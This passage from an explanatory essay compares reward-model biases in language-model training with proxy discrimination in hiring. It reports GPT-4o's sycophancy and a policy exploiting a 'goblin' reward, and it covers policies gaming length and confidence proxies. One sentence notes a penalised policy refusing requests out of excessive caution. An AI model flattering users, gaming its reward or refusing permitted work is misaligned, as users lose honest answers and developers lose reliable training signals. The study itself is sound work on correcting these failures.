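The ratings were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and a policy can learn to give them. The case also fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that people favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, as ChatGPT users do.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem, and none of them tested for sycophancy. The company tried the model on a small number of users, but judged the results partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used in training, so a bias in the ratings could affect both the training and the test. Albemarle's validation study had a similar weakness, because it compared test scores only with supervisors' opinions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released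 it because users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The company called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI didn't report a training run without the new signal, or how much more often the updated model agreed with users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later account but no more specific.

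### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

The second case is better documented. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

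OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. A goblin metaphor is probably evidence of playfulness, so a reward model could reasonably give it some weight. But a policy can mention goblins in any answer, and it learns to do so more often if that raises the score.

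The habit then spread to training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion even though the reward did not apply. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of these examples, so a habit learned from one reward could pass into the training data of a later model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and used the words even more than GPT-5.4.

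The comparison of answers to the same task is stronger evidence than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it connects a particular reward signal to a particular word. But it shows only the direction of the preference. OpenAI didn't report how much the word "goblin" raised the score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward gave the word too much weight or a reasonable weight that the policy then exploited. The instructions for the personality also asked for playful language, which would have produced some mentions of goblins even without the reward. OpenAI inferred the spread of the word from mentions that rose together, not from a training run without the reward.

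### Where Phelps's model stops

Phelps's model explains how a reward model can learn to give weight to length or agreement, and how large that weight should be for a given collection of answers. But once a policy can add length or agreement to its answers at will, a weight that was optimal before training may be too large afterwards.

Solving over-reliance therefore doesn't solve the harm from training, or vice versa. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 points raised the share of padded answers from half to 98%. If that bonus were twice the optimal weight and the developer halved it, the share would still reach 88%.

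To predict whether a bonus for a feature will do harm, a developer needs to know how quality changes when the policy changes that feature, which correlations in existing answers don't show. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) adds that a rule based on causes has bounded error when people adapt to it, whereas a rule that uses other correlations may be gamed.

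Developers can edit an answer and see whether it gets better, which gives them an advantage over employers, who can't give an applicant a different history. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such an edit by lengthening answers without adding content. A policy can make the same edit during training, and the reward models would have given it a higher score in 60% of the pairs.

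## Trials of removing or penalising the proxy

The most direct remedy for a harmful proxy is to remove it. Lawmakers have hidden criminal records from employers, and AI developers have subtracted the effect of length from reward models' scores. In both fields, another proxy has sometimes replaced the one removed.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Many American job application forms have a box that applicants must tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question on the form, and usually at the first interview too, but employers can still check records later. In New Jersey they may do so after the first interview, and in New York City after making a conditional job offer. Supporters expect employers to find it harder to reject someone they have met. They also hope the laws will reduce Black unemployment, because by one estimate 25% of Black Americans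 have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested these laws by sending employers about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men before and after New Jersey and New York City banned the box in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction, a one-year employment gap, or a GED (a high-school equivalency certificate) instead of a diploma.

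Many companies had never asked about criminal records, so the laws changed nothing for them. Agan and Starr measured how the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it. This removes the effect of anything else that changed the gap at both kinds of company.

Agan and Starr found that companies whose application forms asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record. Before ban-the-box laws prohibited the question, white applicants to these companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they received 43% more.

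Doleac and Hansen (2018) note in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* that white applicants with records gained the most in this experiment, because employers seemed to assume that no white applicant had a record. Black applicants' callback rate ended up between the earlier rates for those with and without records, so the laws helped Black applicants with records and hurt those without.

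### Where the weight went

Phelps's model predicts this shift. While an employer can see whether an applicant has a record, race adds nothing to that particular piece of information. Once the record is hidden, race becomes a clue to it. For an evaluator who adds up weighted traits, the rule is

new weight on race = old weight on race + weight on a record × difference in conviction rates

An earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), gives enough figures to test this. Companies with the box called back 8.4% of applicants with a conviction and 13.6% of those without, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. If employers had replaced the missing answer with each race's national conviction rate, the racial gap in callbacks should have grown by 5.2 × (0.25 − 0.06), or about 1 point, but it grew by about 4. By this formula,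 a change that large would be reasonable only if conviction rates differed by 77 points.

The calculation is rough because young men applying for entry-level jobs have different conviction rates from the whole population, and because an employer who calls only the most promising applicants can react sharply to a small difference between them. But Agan and Starr reached a similar conclusion in the published version, attributing the result to exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the employers were practising inaccurate statistical discrimination.

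The employers also didn't use every available clue. A GED or a gap in employment might hint at a criminal record, but neither had a significant effect on callbacks.

### Whether employment changed too

The evidence on employment is weaker than the evidence on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. Places adopted ban-the-box laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in employment where a law had taken effect with changes elsewhere. Among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group they focused on, the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men, although the Hispanic result was only marginally significant.

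Older Black men without a degree became more likely to have a job. Doleac and Hansen take this as a sign of statistical discrimination, because employers who simply disliked Black workers would have had no reason to favour older ones. The harm was also smaller where Black people made up more of the population and when unemployment was low, both of which make it harder for employers to reject a whole group.

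Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. After correcting them, Burton and Wasser got similar estimates from the survey Doleac and Hansen had used. But the American Community Survey no longer showed a significant effect, even though its much larger sample should make an effect of this size easier to detect. The estimates from the two surveys differed by a statistically significant amount, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why.

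Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the data to 2019 in *Ban-the-Box Laws* and found no significant effect on young Black men's employment over the whole period. For 2004 to 2014 they reproduced a fall of three to four points, but it came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Such laws affect a small share of all jobs, so Kaestner and Wang consider an effect that large implausible and possibly spurious. Laws covering private employers hardly existed before 2010 and became common only after 2014.

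Their own result isn't decisive either, because they could match laws to people's homes only approximately, which tends to hide real effects. Weak enforcement may also have limited the laws' effects. In 2016, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still had the question on their forms illegally.

None of this undermines the callback experiment, which studied private employers and assigned race and records at random. There is good evidence that hiding records changed whom employers called, but it's uncertain whether this changed who got jobs.

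In *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, the workers' advocacy group NELP objects to using such findings against the laws. It argues that employers who treat skin colour as a shorthand for criminality are breaking Title VII. This legal argument doesn't dispute the numbers, but it does show that lawmakers can forbid the substitute as well as the original proxy. Such a ban is easier to write into law than to enforce, but in hiring at least, everyone knows which substitute to look for.

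### Subtracting a direction from a reward model

A developer can't hide length from a reward model in the way a law hides a record, because the model has to read the answer. Fein and colleagues instead remove information about length from the numbers that the model computes while reading. Their method, null-space projection, works on a finished reward model without retraining it:

1. They give the model a set of questions, each with a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer.
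2. For each answer they record h, the list of internal numbers from which the model calculates its score.
3. They subtract the average h of the concise answers from the average h of the wordy ones. After rescaling to length one, the result is a direction p that points from concise towards wordy.
4. For every new answer, they calculate how far h extends along p and subtract that part before the model computes the score.

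In symbols, the last step replaces h with

h − α(p · h)p

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. Since the score is w · h + b, the correction changes it by −α(p · h)(w · p). The term w · p is positive if the model rewards wordiness and negative if it penalises it, so the same procedure can correct either error. To remove several biases at once, the developer first adjusts the directions so that they don't overlap.

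The method reduced the preference for wordy answers in DeBERTa and the penalty for them in the newer reward models, without making any model noticeably worse at judging concise answers. It also reduced the bias towards answer options in certain positions.

Fein and colleagues found the hedging direction by comparing pairs of answers with and without an expression of doubt. Removing this direction reduced the penalty on hedged correct answers. It also made the models' remaining preferences more sensible, since they preferred the direct version of an answer when they ranked the options correctly and the hedged version when they ranked them wrongly. Accuracy on RewardBench2 did not fall significantly.

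The method did not work well on two biases, agreement with the user and sensitivity to particular language models' styles. Fein and colleagues suspect that these biases are too entangled with other features for one direction to capture them. Agreement is a plausible example, because it is a fault only when the user is wrong. Subtracting a general "agrees with the user" direction would also lower the scores of answers that rightly confirm what the user said.

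### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues compared null-space projection with post-hoc reward calibration, a simpler method by Huang and colleagues (2025). It fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score, then subtracts the curve's value from each answer's score. Lamparth and colleagues applied both methods to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to every question.

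On AlpacaEval, a collection of chat requests, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the questions were pooled. But among answers to the same question, which are the only ones best-of-N selection compares, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Suppose one question needs 100 words and its answers score 1, while another needs 500 words and its answers score 3. Length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question, but across both questions the score rises by half a point per hundred words. A developer who subtracts that slope penalises longer answers to the same question by half a point per hundred words, where there was no bias before.

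| Reward model | Correlation within questions, before | After projection | After calibration | Win rate after projection | Win rate after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
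| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers the calibrated reward model selected with those the uncorrected one selected. Calibration made three of the models favour shorter answers instead of longer ones. On school mathematics problems it had the opposite effect, and all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. The accuracy of the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

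Projection did better overall, but three of its inventors, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also worked on this comparison. The comparison used calibration at a standard setting without tuning it, although Huang and colleagues had reported better results with a stronger setting on another test. Most of the differences in win rate are also small. The clearest finding is that a method can almost eliminate the correlation it targets without making the reward model's choices any less biased. Projection also failed on AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose selected answers won only 46.2% of the time.

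### Penalising length during training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and charge the policy for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tried three values of λ, with four training runs for each:

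| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The policy answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA in its own words and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. For TriviaQA, it also stated how likely each answer was to be right.

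The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended. But the policy became more confident while getting many more TriviaQA questions wrong, so the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them.

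Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models score hedges. A hedge uses tokens and lowers the score, so the pressure to be brief and the reward model both push the policy to drop it. They didn't test this explanation directly, for example by measuring how much the reward model favoured confidence in the policy's new answers. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy. Something else about the penalty may have damaged the policy's recall of facts, with confidence rising alongside.

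The size of the penalty also matters. Lamparth and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens during training, and without a penalty the average grew by only 12 tokens, so there was little lengthening to undo. With λ = 4, answers ended up close to their original length and accuracy fell by four points, which could be chance. Only λ = 8 did clear damage, and it made answers shorter than they were before training. The researchers think the milder penalty shows an early stage of the same problem, which four runs were too few to confirm. But a penalty just large enough to cancel the bias may instead do little harm. Accuracy varied a lot between runs at λ = 8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.52, and the study covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training questions.

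Other length penalties have had mixed results. Miao and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues review, found that policies trained with a similar penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing requests out of excessive caution. They showed this with examples and didn't measure whether the penalty had increased the refusals. Li, Lou and colleagues scaled down the reward for long answers, and their models then scored higher on chat tests, though such scores wouldn't necessarily reveal unwarranted confidence.

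The side effects of a length penalty may depend on which other traits short answers tend to have. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the policy in the GRPO experiment did not become significantly more likely to give in when a user objected.

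### Why tests on fixed answers miss substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of result reward bias substitution. After a correction for one bias, the policy's answers shift on another irrelevant feature, and their true quality doesn't improve. They prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish this from a successful correction, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

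The proof uses a simplified policy. The features of its answers have a joint normal distribution before training, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The ideal policy then has a simple form, and removing the reward for length changes the average of any other feature by

−(weight on length) × (covariance of that feature with length) / β

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. For example, the covariance between length and confidence is negative if that model's longer answers tend to be less confident.

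Take one reward model, one correction and one test set, and use them with four different starting models. With a weight of 0.4 on length, β = 1, and covariances of 0.5, −0.5 or zero, the results are:

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.2 | +0.2 | Success with a side effect |
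| Better, and less confident | −0.2 | +0.2 | Bias substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same test score because they use the same reward model and test answers. Only the starting model differs, and the test set contains no information about it. Adding more test answers of the same kind, or checking them for more biases, would not provide that information.

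In this simplified case, the change in confidence doesn't depend on whether the reward model favours confidence. Shorter answers become more common, and this starting model's shorter answers happen to be more confident.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of training. The problem also arises only because test answers usually don't come from the starting model. A developer who drew them from that model could see the covariances in the formula.

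A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they also examine policies' answers with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by changes in those answers. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality, which the reward model was supposed to estimate.

### What thirty published methods reported

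Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to establish success in their sense:

- Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. For two of these, the methods of Fein and Huang, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test.
- Twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't check a stated list of other biases.
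- Thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

One of the five is a length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. Park and colleagues described the fall as statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. In other settings the changes were within the noise.

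The review shows a gap in reporting, but it doesn't show that the methods failed. Many of the twelve may well be good, since they improved answers on the measures their inventors used. The standard is also strict, because a change in any other irrelevant feature rules out a clean success even if the answers improve. Still, none of the reviewed works measured the confidence of the policy's answers, which changed in the GRPO experiment.

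### How substitution differs between hiring and training

Employers who can't see criminal records give race more weight, as a stand-in for the missing information. When a developer subtracts the effect of length from a reward model's scores, the change happens in the answers rather than in how the model judges them. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting the best straight-line estimate of that effect leaves the score's reliance on the other listed features unchanged in the test set.

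Removing one proxy from a score can strengthen best-of-N selection for another. Suppose a score is the sum of length and confidence, which vary equally and independently. With N = 4, the selected answer is on average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean on each. If the developer removes length from the score, the figure for confidence rises to 1.03. The reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed, but length no longer affects which answer is selected.

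Training that stops at a fixed distance from the starting model behaves similarly, because the policy can use all of that distance to change confidence. With a fixed β, as in the four-model example, confidence changes only if it correlates with length. So the way a developer limits training affects how much substitution to expect.

The two kinds of substitution also need different tests. Agan and Starr detected the shift in hiring by sending employers matched applications. The equivalent test for a reward model is to score matched answers that differ only in confidence. That test could give the same result before and after a correction for length, so the developer has to look at what the policy now writes.

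Developers can also cause the kind of substitution seen in hiring. If they train a new reward model on the same labels without information about length, it will give more weight to whatever else predicts those labels, such as the number of bullet points. Null-space projection avoids this because the remaining weights stay fixed, but the model's internal representations may still encode length in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

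### When removal still helps

Removal is safest for a proxy that carries no information at all, such as the position of an answer option.

Removing a proxy also works better when the evaluator has a good measurement of quality. If the score in the best-of-N example also includes quality, with three times the weight of length or confidence, removing length raises the selected answer's quality from 0.93 to 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, and its confidence only from 0.31 to 0.33. Most of the selection pressure shifts to quality because quality already had the most weight in the score. The Boston Symphony's judges also had a good measurement of quality, whereas an employer reading an application form has much less information once the record is hidden.

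When length carries some real information, removing part of its effect may be better than removing all of it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting different fractions of the estimated effect and measuring the quality of the resulting answers. If a smaller correction improves quality and the full one lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is probably removing useful information.

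To judge any correction, a developer should train a model or select answers with and without it, then compare the quality of the answers using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family. Such a list can't cover every bias. In an audit they cite, the reward model from their GRPO experiment favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a strong AI judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

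The spread of the scores also needs checking. If a correction halves the gaps between scores, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling β. The policy then moves less towards every rewarded feature, including quality, and a developer could mistake this weaker training for successful removal of the bias.

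## Trials of better information, corrected data and alternative models

Removing a proxy leaves an evaluator with less information. Under Phelps's model, the evaluator could instead gain information by measuring quality better, and would then have less reason to rely on the proxy. Two economic studies followed American employers who started to do this.

### Job tests and drug tests

Many people expect job tests to reduce minority hiring, because minority applicants score lower on average. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retail chain with 1,363 stores that hired from paper forms and interviews until June 1999. Over the next year, the chain installed computer kiosks where people applied and took a 100-question personality test measuring traits such as conscientiousness. Managers saw a colour-coded result and hired almost nobody from the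 lowest-scoring quarter. Stores got the kiosks at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare stores with and without the test over the same period.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 below, but the racial mix of new hires didn't change. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs 10% to 12% longer, and the gains were large for both minority and white workers.

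Autor and Scarborough explain this by extending Phelps's model. In their model, a test reduces a group's hiring only if its scores are less favorable to the group than the employer's earlier judgments were. If the interview and the test are both unbiased, the test only adds precision, which slightly helps the group with the lower mean.

The effect of adding a test on the groups' hiring rates can be very small. Suppose two equal-sized groups differ in average quality by 0.19, with a variance of 0.27 within each group and an error variance of 0.45 for the interview. These numbers are close to those in Autor and Scarborough's simulation. Two people from different groups who interview equally well then get quality estimates 0.12 apart. Adding a test as reliable as the interview cuts that gap to 0.09. But if the employer hires 9% of applicants, one group's hiring rate only falls from 13.5% to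 12.8%, and the other's only rises from 4.4% to 5.1%. The unchanged racial mix at the retail chain therefore fits Phelps's model, but it can't show that managers relied less on race.

Drug tests had a larger effect. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, studied 14 states that passed laws encouraging employers to test for drugs and seven that passed laws restricting it. In states that encouraged testing, the share of low-skilled Black men working in industries that test heavily rose by 7% to 10% compared with states without such a law, and by up to 30% compared with states that restricted testing.

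The likely reason is that many employers had been wrong about drug use. In surveys from 1990 to 2006, 13% of white and 12% of Black Americans reported recent use, but 95% of respondents to a 1989 survey described the typical drug user as Black. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the part of the gap based on accurate beliefs was close to zero, so a test could remove nearly all of the gap. Wozniak couldn't rule out that employers instead had accurate beliefs about Black applicants on average but knew more about individual white ones. Wozniak also had no record of which employers tested, so the study compares industries and states.

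Autor and Scarborough cite similar evidence from a 2006 study by Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, who found that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire minority workers. The reverse happened to callbacks when "ban the box" laws hid the records.

Better information can help a reward model in the same way only if the new reading does not share the old one's bias. A fact-checking assistant that trusts confident text would fail this condition. Developers must also retrain the reward model on labels that reflect the better reading, so that it puts less weight on the proxy.

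### Better readings for raters

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran a trial much like the retail chain's. Raters judged pairs of answers under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also got notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain. In the third, they could also use search engines and AI assistants, and they had to look up factual claims and have code run.

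The same people labelled a different but comparable set of pairs under each arrangement. Before the trial, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. The first arrangement raised that average by 0.4 points, the second by 1.1 and the third by 3.2.

Better information clearly improved the labels, but the average score doesn't show whether the raters relied less on length or confidence. A reward model can become more accurate by detecting more errors while still rewarding length as much as before.

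*JudgmentBench* measures expert raters' reliance on length. Its 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, compared legal documents that an AI had written at different levels of quality. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. The lawyers had picked the better document 66.9% of the time, and *JudgmentBench* estimates that about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part of the advantage, they would have picked it about 56% of the time.

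Expertise evidently doesn't stop people from relying on length. They had little reason to stop in this collection, since the longer document was nearly always the better one.

The lawyers also scored documents against a rubric of specific criteria written by legal experts. This took a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation instead of 1.9, and the better document got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Perhaps the rubrics were poor, or lawyers recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. But 54% is also close to the 56% that remains after subtracting the part associated with length, so the rubric may have drawn the lawyers' attention away from length, which was the best clue they had. If so, replacing the vague standards the Supreme Court complained about in *Albemarle* with specific ones would reduce reliance on a proxy but lower accuracy wherever the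 proxy is informative. The similarity of the two figures could be a coincidence, though, and the 66% estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it.

### Reward models that judge content better

The benchmark RM-Bench provides more direct evidence about reward models themselves. It takes a better and a worse answer to the same question and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Developers can then compare a model's accuracy when the style favours the better answer, when the styles match, and when the style favours the worse answer. A model that ignored style would score about the same in all three cases.

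The table shows results Liu, Zeng and colleagues report for four models trained on the same 26 million pairs. The last column gives a style bonus calculated from the first and third accuracies, assuming that differences between scores are normally distributed. The bonus is measured in standard deviations of those differences.

| Reward model | Style favours better answer | Styles match | Style favours worse answer | Implied style bonus |
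|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.39 |

The bonus is a better measure than the gap between columns because the accuracies have to converge as a model approaches 100%. The bonus falls by about a quarter in the Qwen models and a third in the Llama models, so Phelps's second prediction, that reliance falls as readings improve, holds in both families. It may not hold for every subject, since Fein and colleagues found that a larger reward model penalised wordy mathematics solutions at least as much as a smaller one. Larger models also differ in more than their ability to judge content, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the reading.

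### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, developers can replace the rater with a check, such as running a program against tests or comparing a number with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out what happens when the check makes mistakes. If it passes a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a share ρ⁻ of right ones, an answer earns on average

reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × correctness

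where correctness is 1 or 0. A check that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones gives right answers 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.1. Its mistakes shrink the difference from 1 to 0.7, but they don't reward length, confidence or agreement.

This assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. But some checkers are language models. If one passes 10% of plainly worded wrong answers and 30% of confident ones, confidence adds 0.2 to a wrong answer's expected reward. Shapira and colleagues call such a bias a specification failure, because a correctly specified check would separate right answers from wrong ones. A biased preference reward, by contrast, may accurately reflect what raters chose.

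Most requests can't be checked completely, so *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) adds checks to an ordinary reward model:

score = λ × reward model's score + sum of (weight × result of each check)

Suppose λ is 1, padding is worth 0.41 points and passing a factual check is worth 2. A padded wrong answer no longer outscores a concise right one. But if both answers are right, the padded one still scores 0.41 higher, so a policy learns to pad. The ideal evaluator in Phelps's model would have lowered its weight on length when the check became available. A developer can imitate this by lowering λ, but that also reduces the weight on everything else the reward model detects.

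*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives AI annotators web search and a tool for running code so that they can check responses themselves. In principle, such an annotator can ignore length once it has confirmed the facts. Wu and Xiao's results give some reason to doubt this, because the language models in their study hardly changed their reliance on proxies when the value of those proxies changed.

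The hiring result partly transfers to reward models. Reward models that judge content better rely less on style, but the trials that gave raters more information measured only accuracy, not reliance on style.

### Adding pairs in which the proxy loses

Developers can also change the data that a reward model learns from. Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs in which an answer has the unwanted feature and loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had measured:

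1. They looked through the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither answer had the feature.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, for example by padding the answer or filling it with jargon.
3. They added the new pair to the data, with the original winner still marked as the winner.
4. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, together with some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

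On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose a feature halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Results for individual features differed widely from the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models chose lists about as often as people did and chose answers that agreed with the user slightly less often.

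This method would be expected to overcorrect. In every added pair, the losing answer has the feature, so the added data train the model to penalize the feature, when the aim was to make the model ignore it. If the original data contain 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, and the answer with the list wins 655 of them, as in Skywork, then adding 310 pairs in which the list loses brings its win rate to exactly half. Adding more than that makes lists count against an answer. For jargon, which won 54.4% of the time, 88 added pairs are enough. The right number of added pairs therefore differs by feature, and a win rate of one half is the right target only for a feature that carries no information.

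The labels are also a problem. Rewriting is a causal method, since it changes one feature and leaves the others alone as far as possible, but no rater judged the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues assumed that the original winner would still win, which is reasonable when the loser has only gained padding but less so when it has gained a list. People chose lists in most of the test pairs, so some of the losing answers might have won once they had one.

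A developer could fix both problems by adding the feature to winners as well as losers and sending a sample of the rewritten pairs to raters. The test should also use rewrites from a different language model. GPT-4o wrote answers for both training and testing here, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise its way of adding jargon.

### Balancing and reweighting the data

Balancing is simpler. If the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, the developer can discard 200 of those pairs, leaving 400 wins for longer answers and 400 for shorter ones. This resembles a quota, but some quotas in Coate and Loury's model require employers to promote unqualified workers, whereas balancing doesn't require weak short answers to win. However, it discards many pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win.

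The harm from correcting for length can be substantial. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) tried balancing the data for length, and also tried a network with a separate output that absorbs the effect of length. Both methods reduced the correlation between length and reward, but they also lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters wanted the longer answer. People often want detail, and sometimes ask for it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another way to remove length bias, also concedes that the correct correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

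In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept all the training pairs but changed how much each one counted. They started with a reward model trained on the Skywork data and estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should improve the model's performance when style favours the worse answer and reduce it when style favours the better one, and retrained the model with those weights.

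| Test | Original model | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours better answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, styles match | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, style favours worse answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The style bonus, calculated as before, fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The model relied less on style, which had helped in some pairs and hurt in others, and its average accuracy on RM-Bench stayed about the same. The row for matched styles shows that it didn't get better at judging content.

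Whether this is an improvement depends on the answers the model will score. The original model might do as well or better on answers written by people who don't know about the reward. But if the answers come from a policy that can add headings to anything, style soon carries little information, and the reweighted model should be safer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet didn't train a policy to test this. They also chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the result on RewardBench 2 is the fairer test of side effects.

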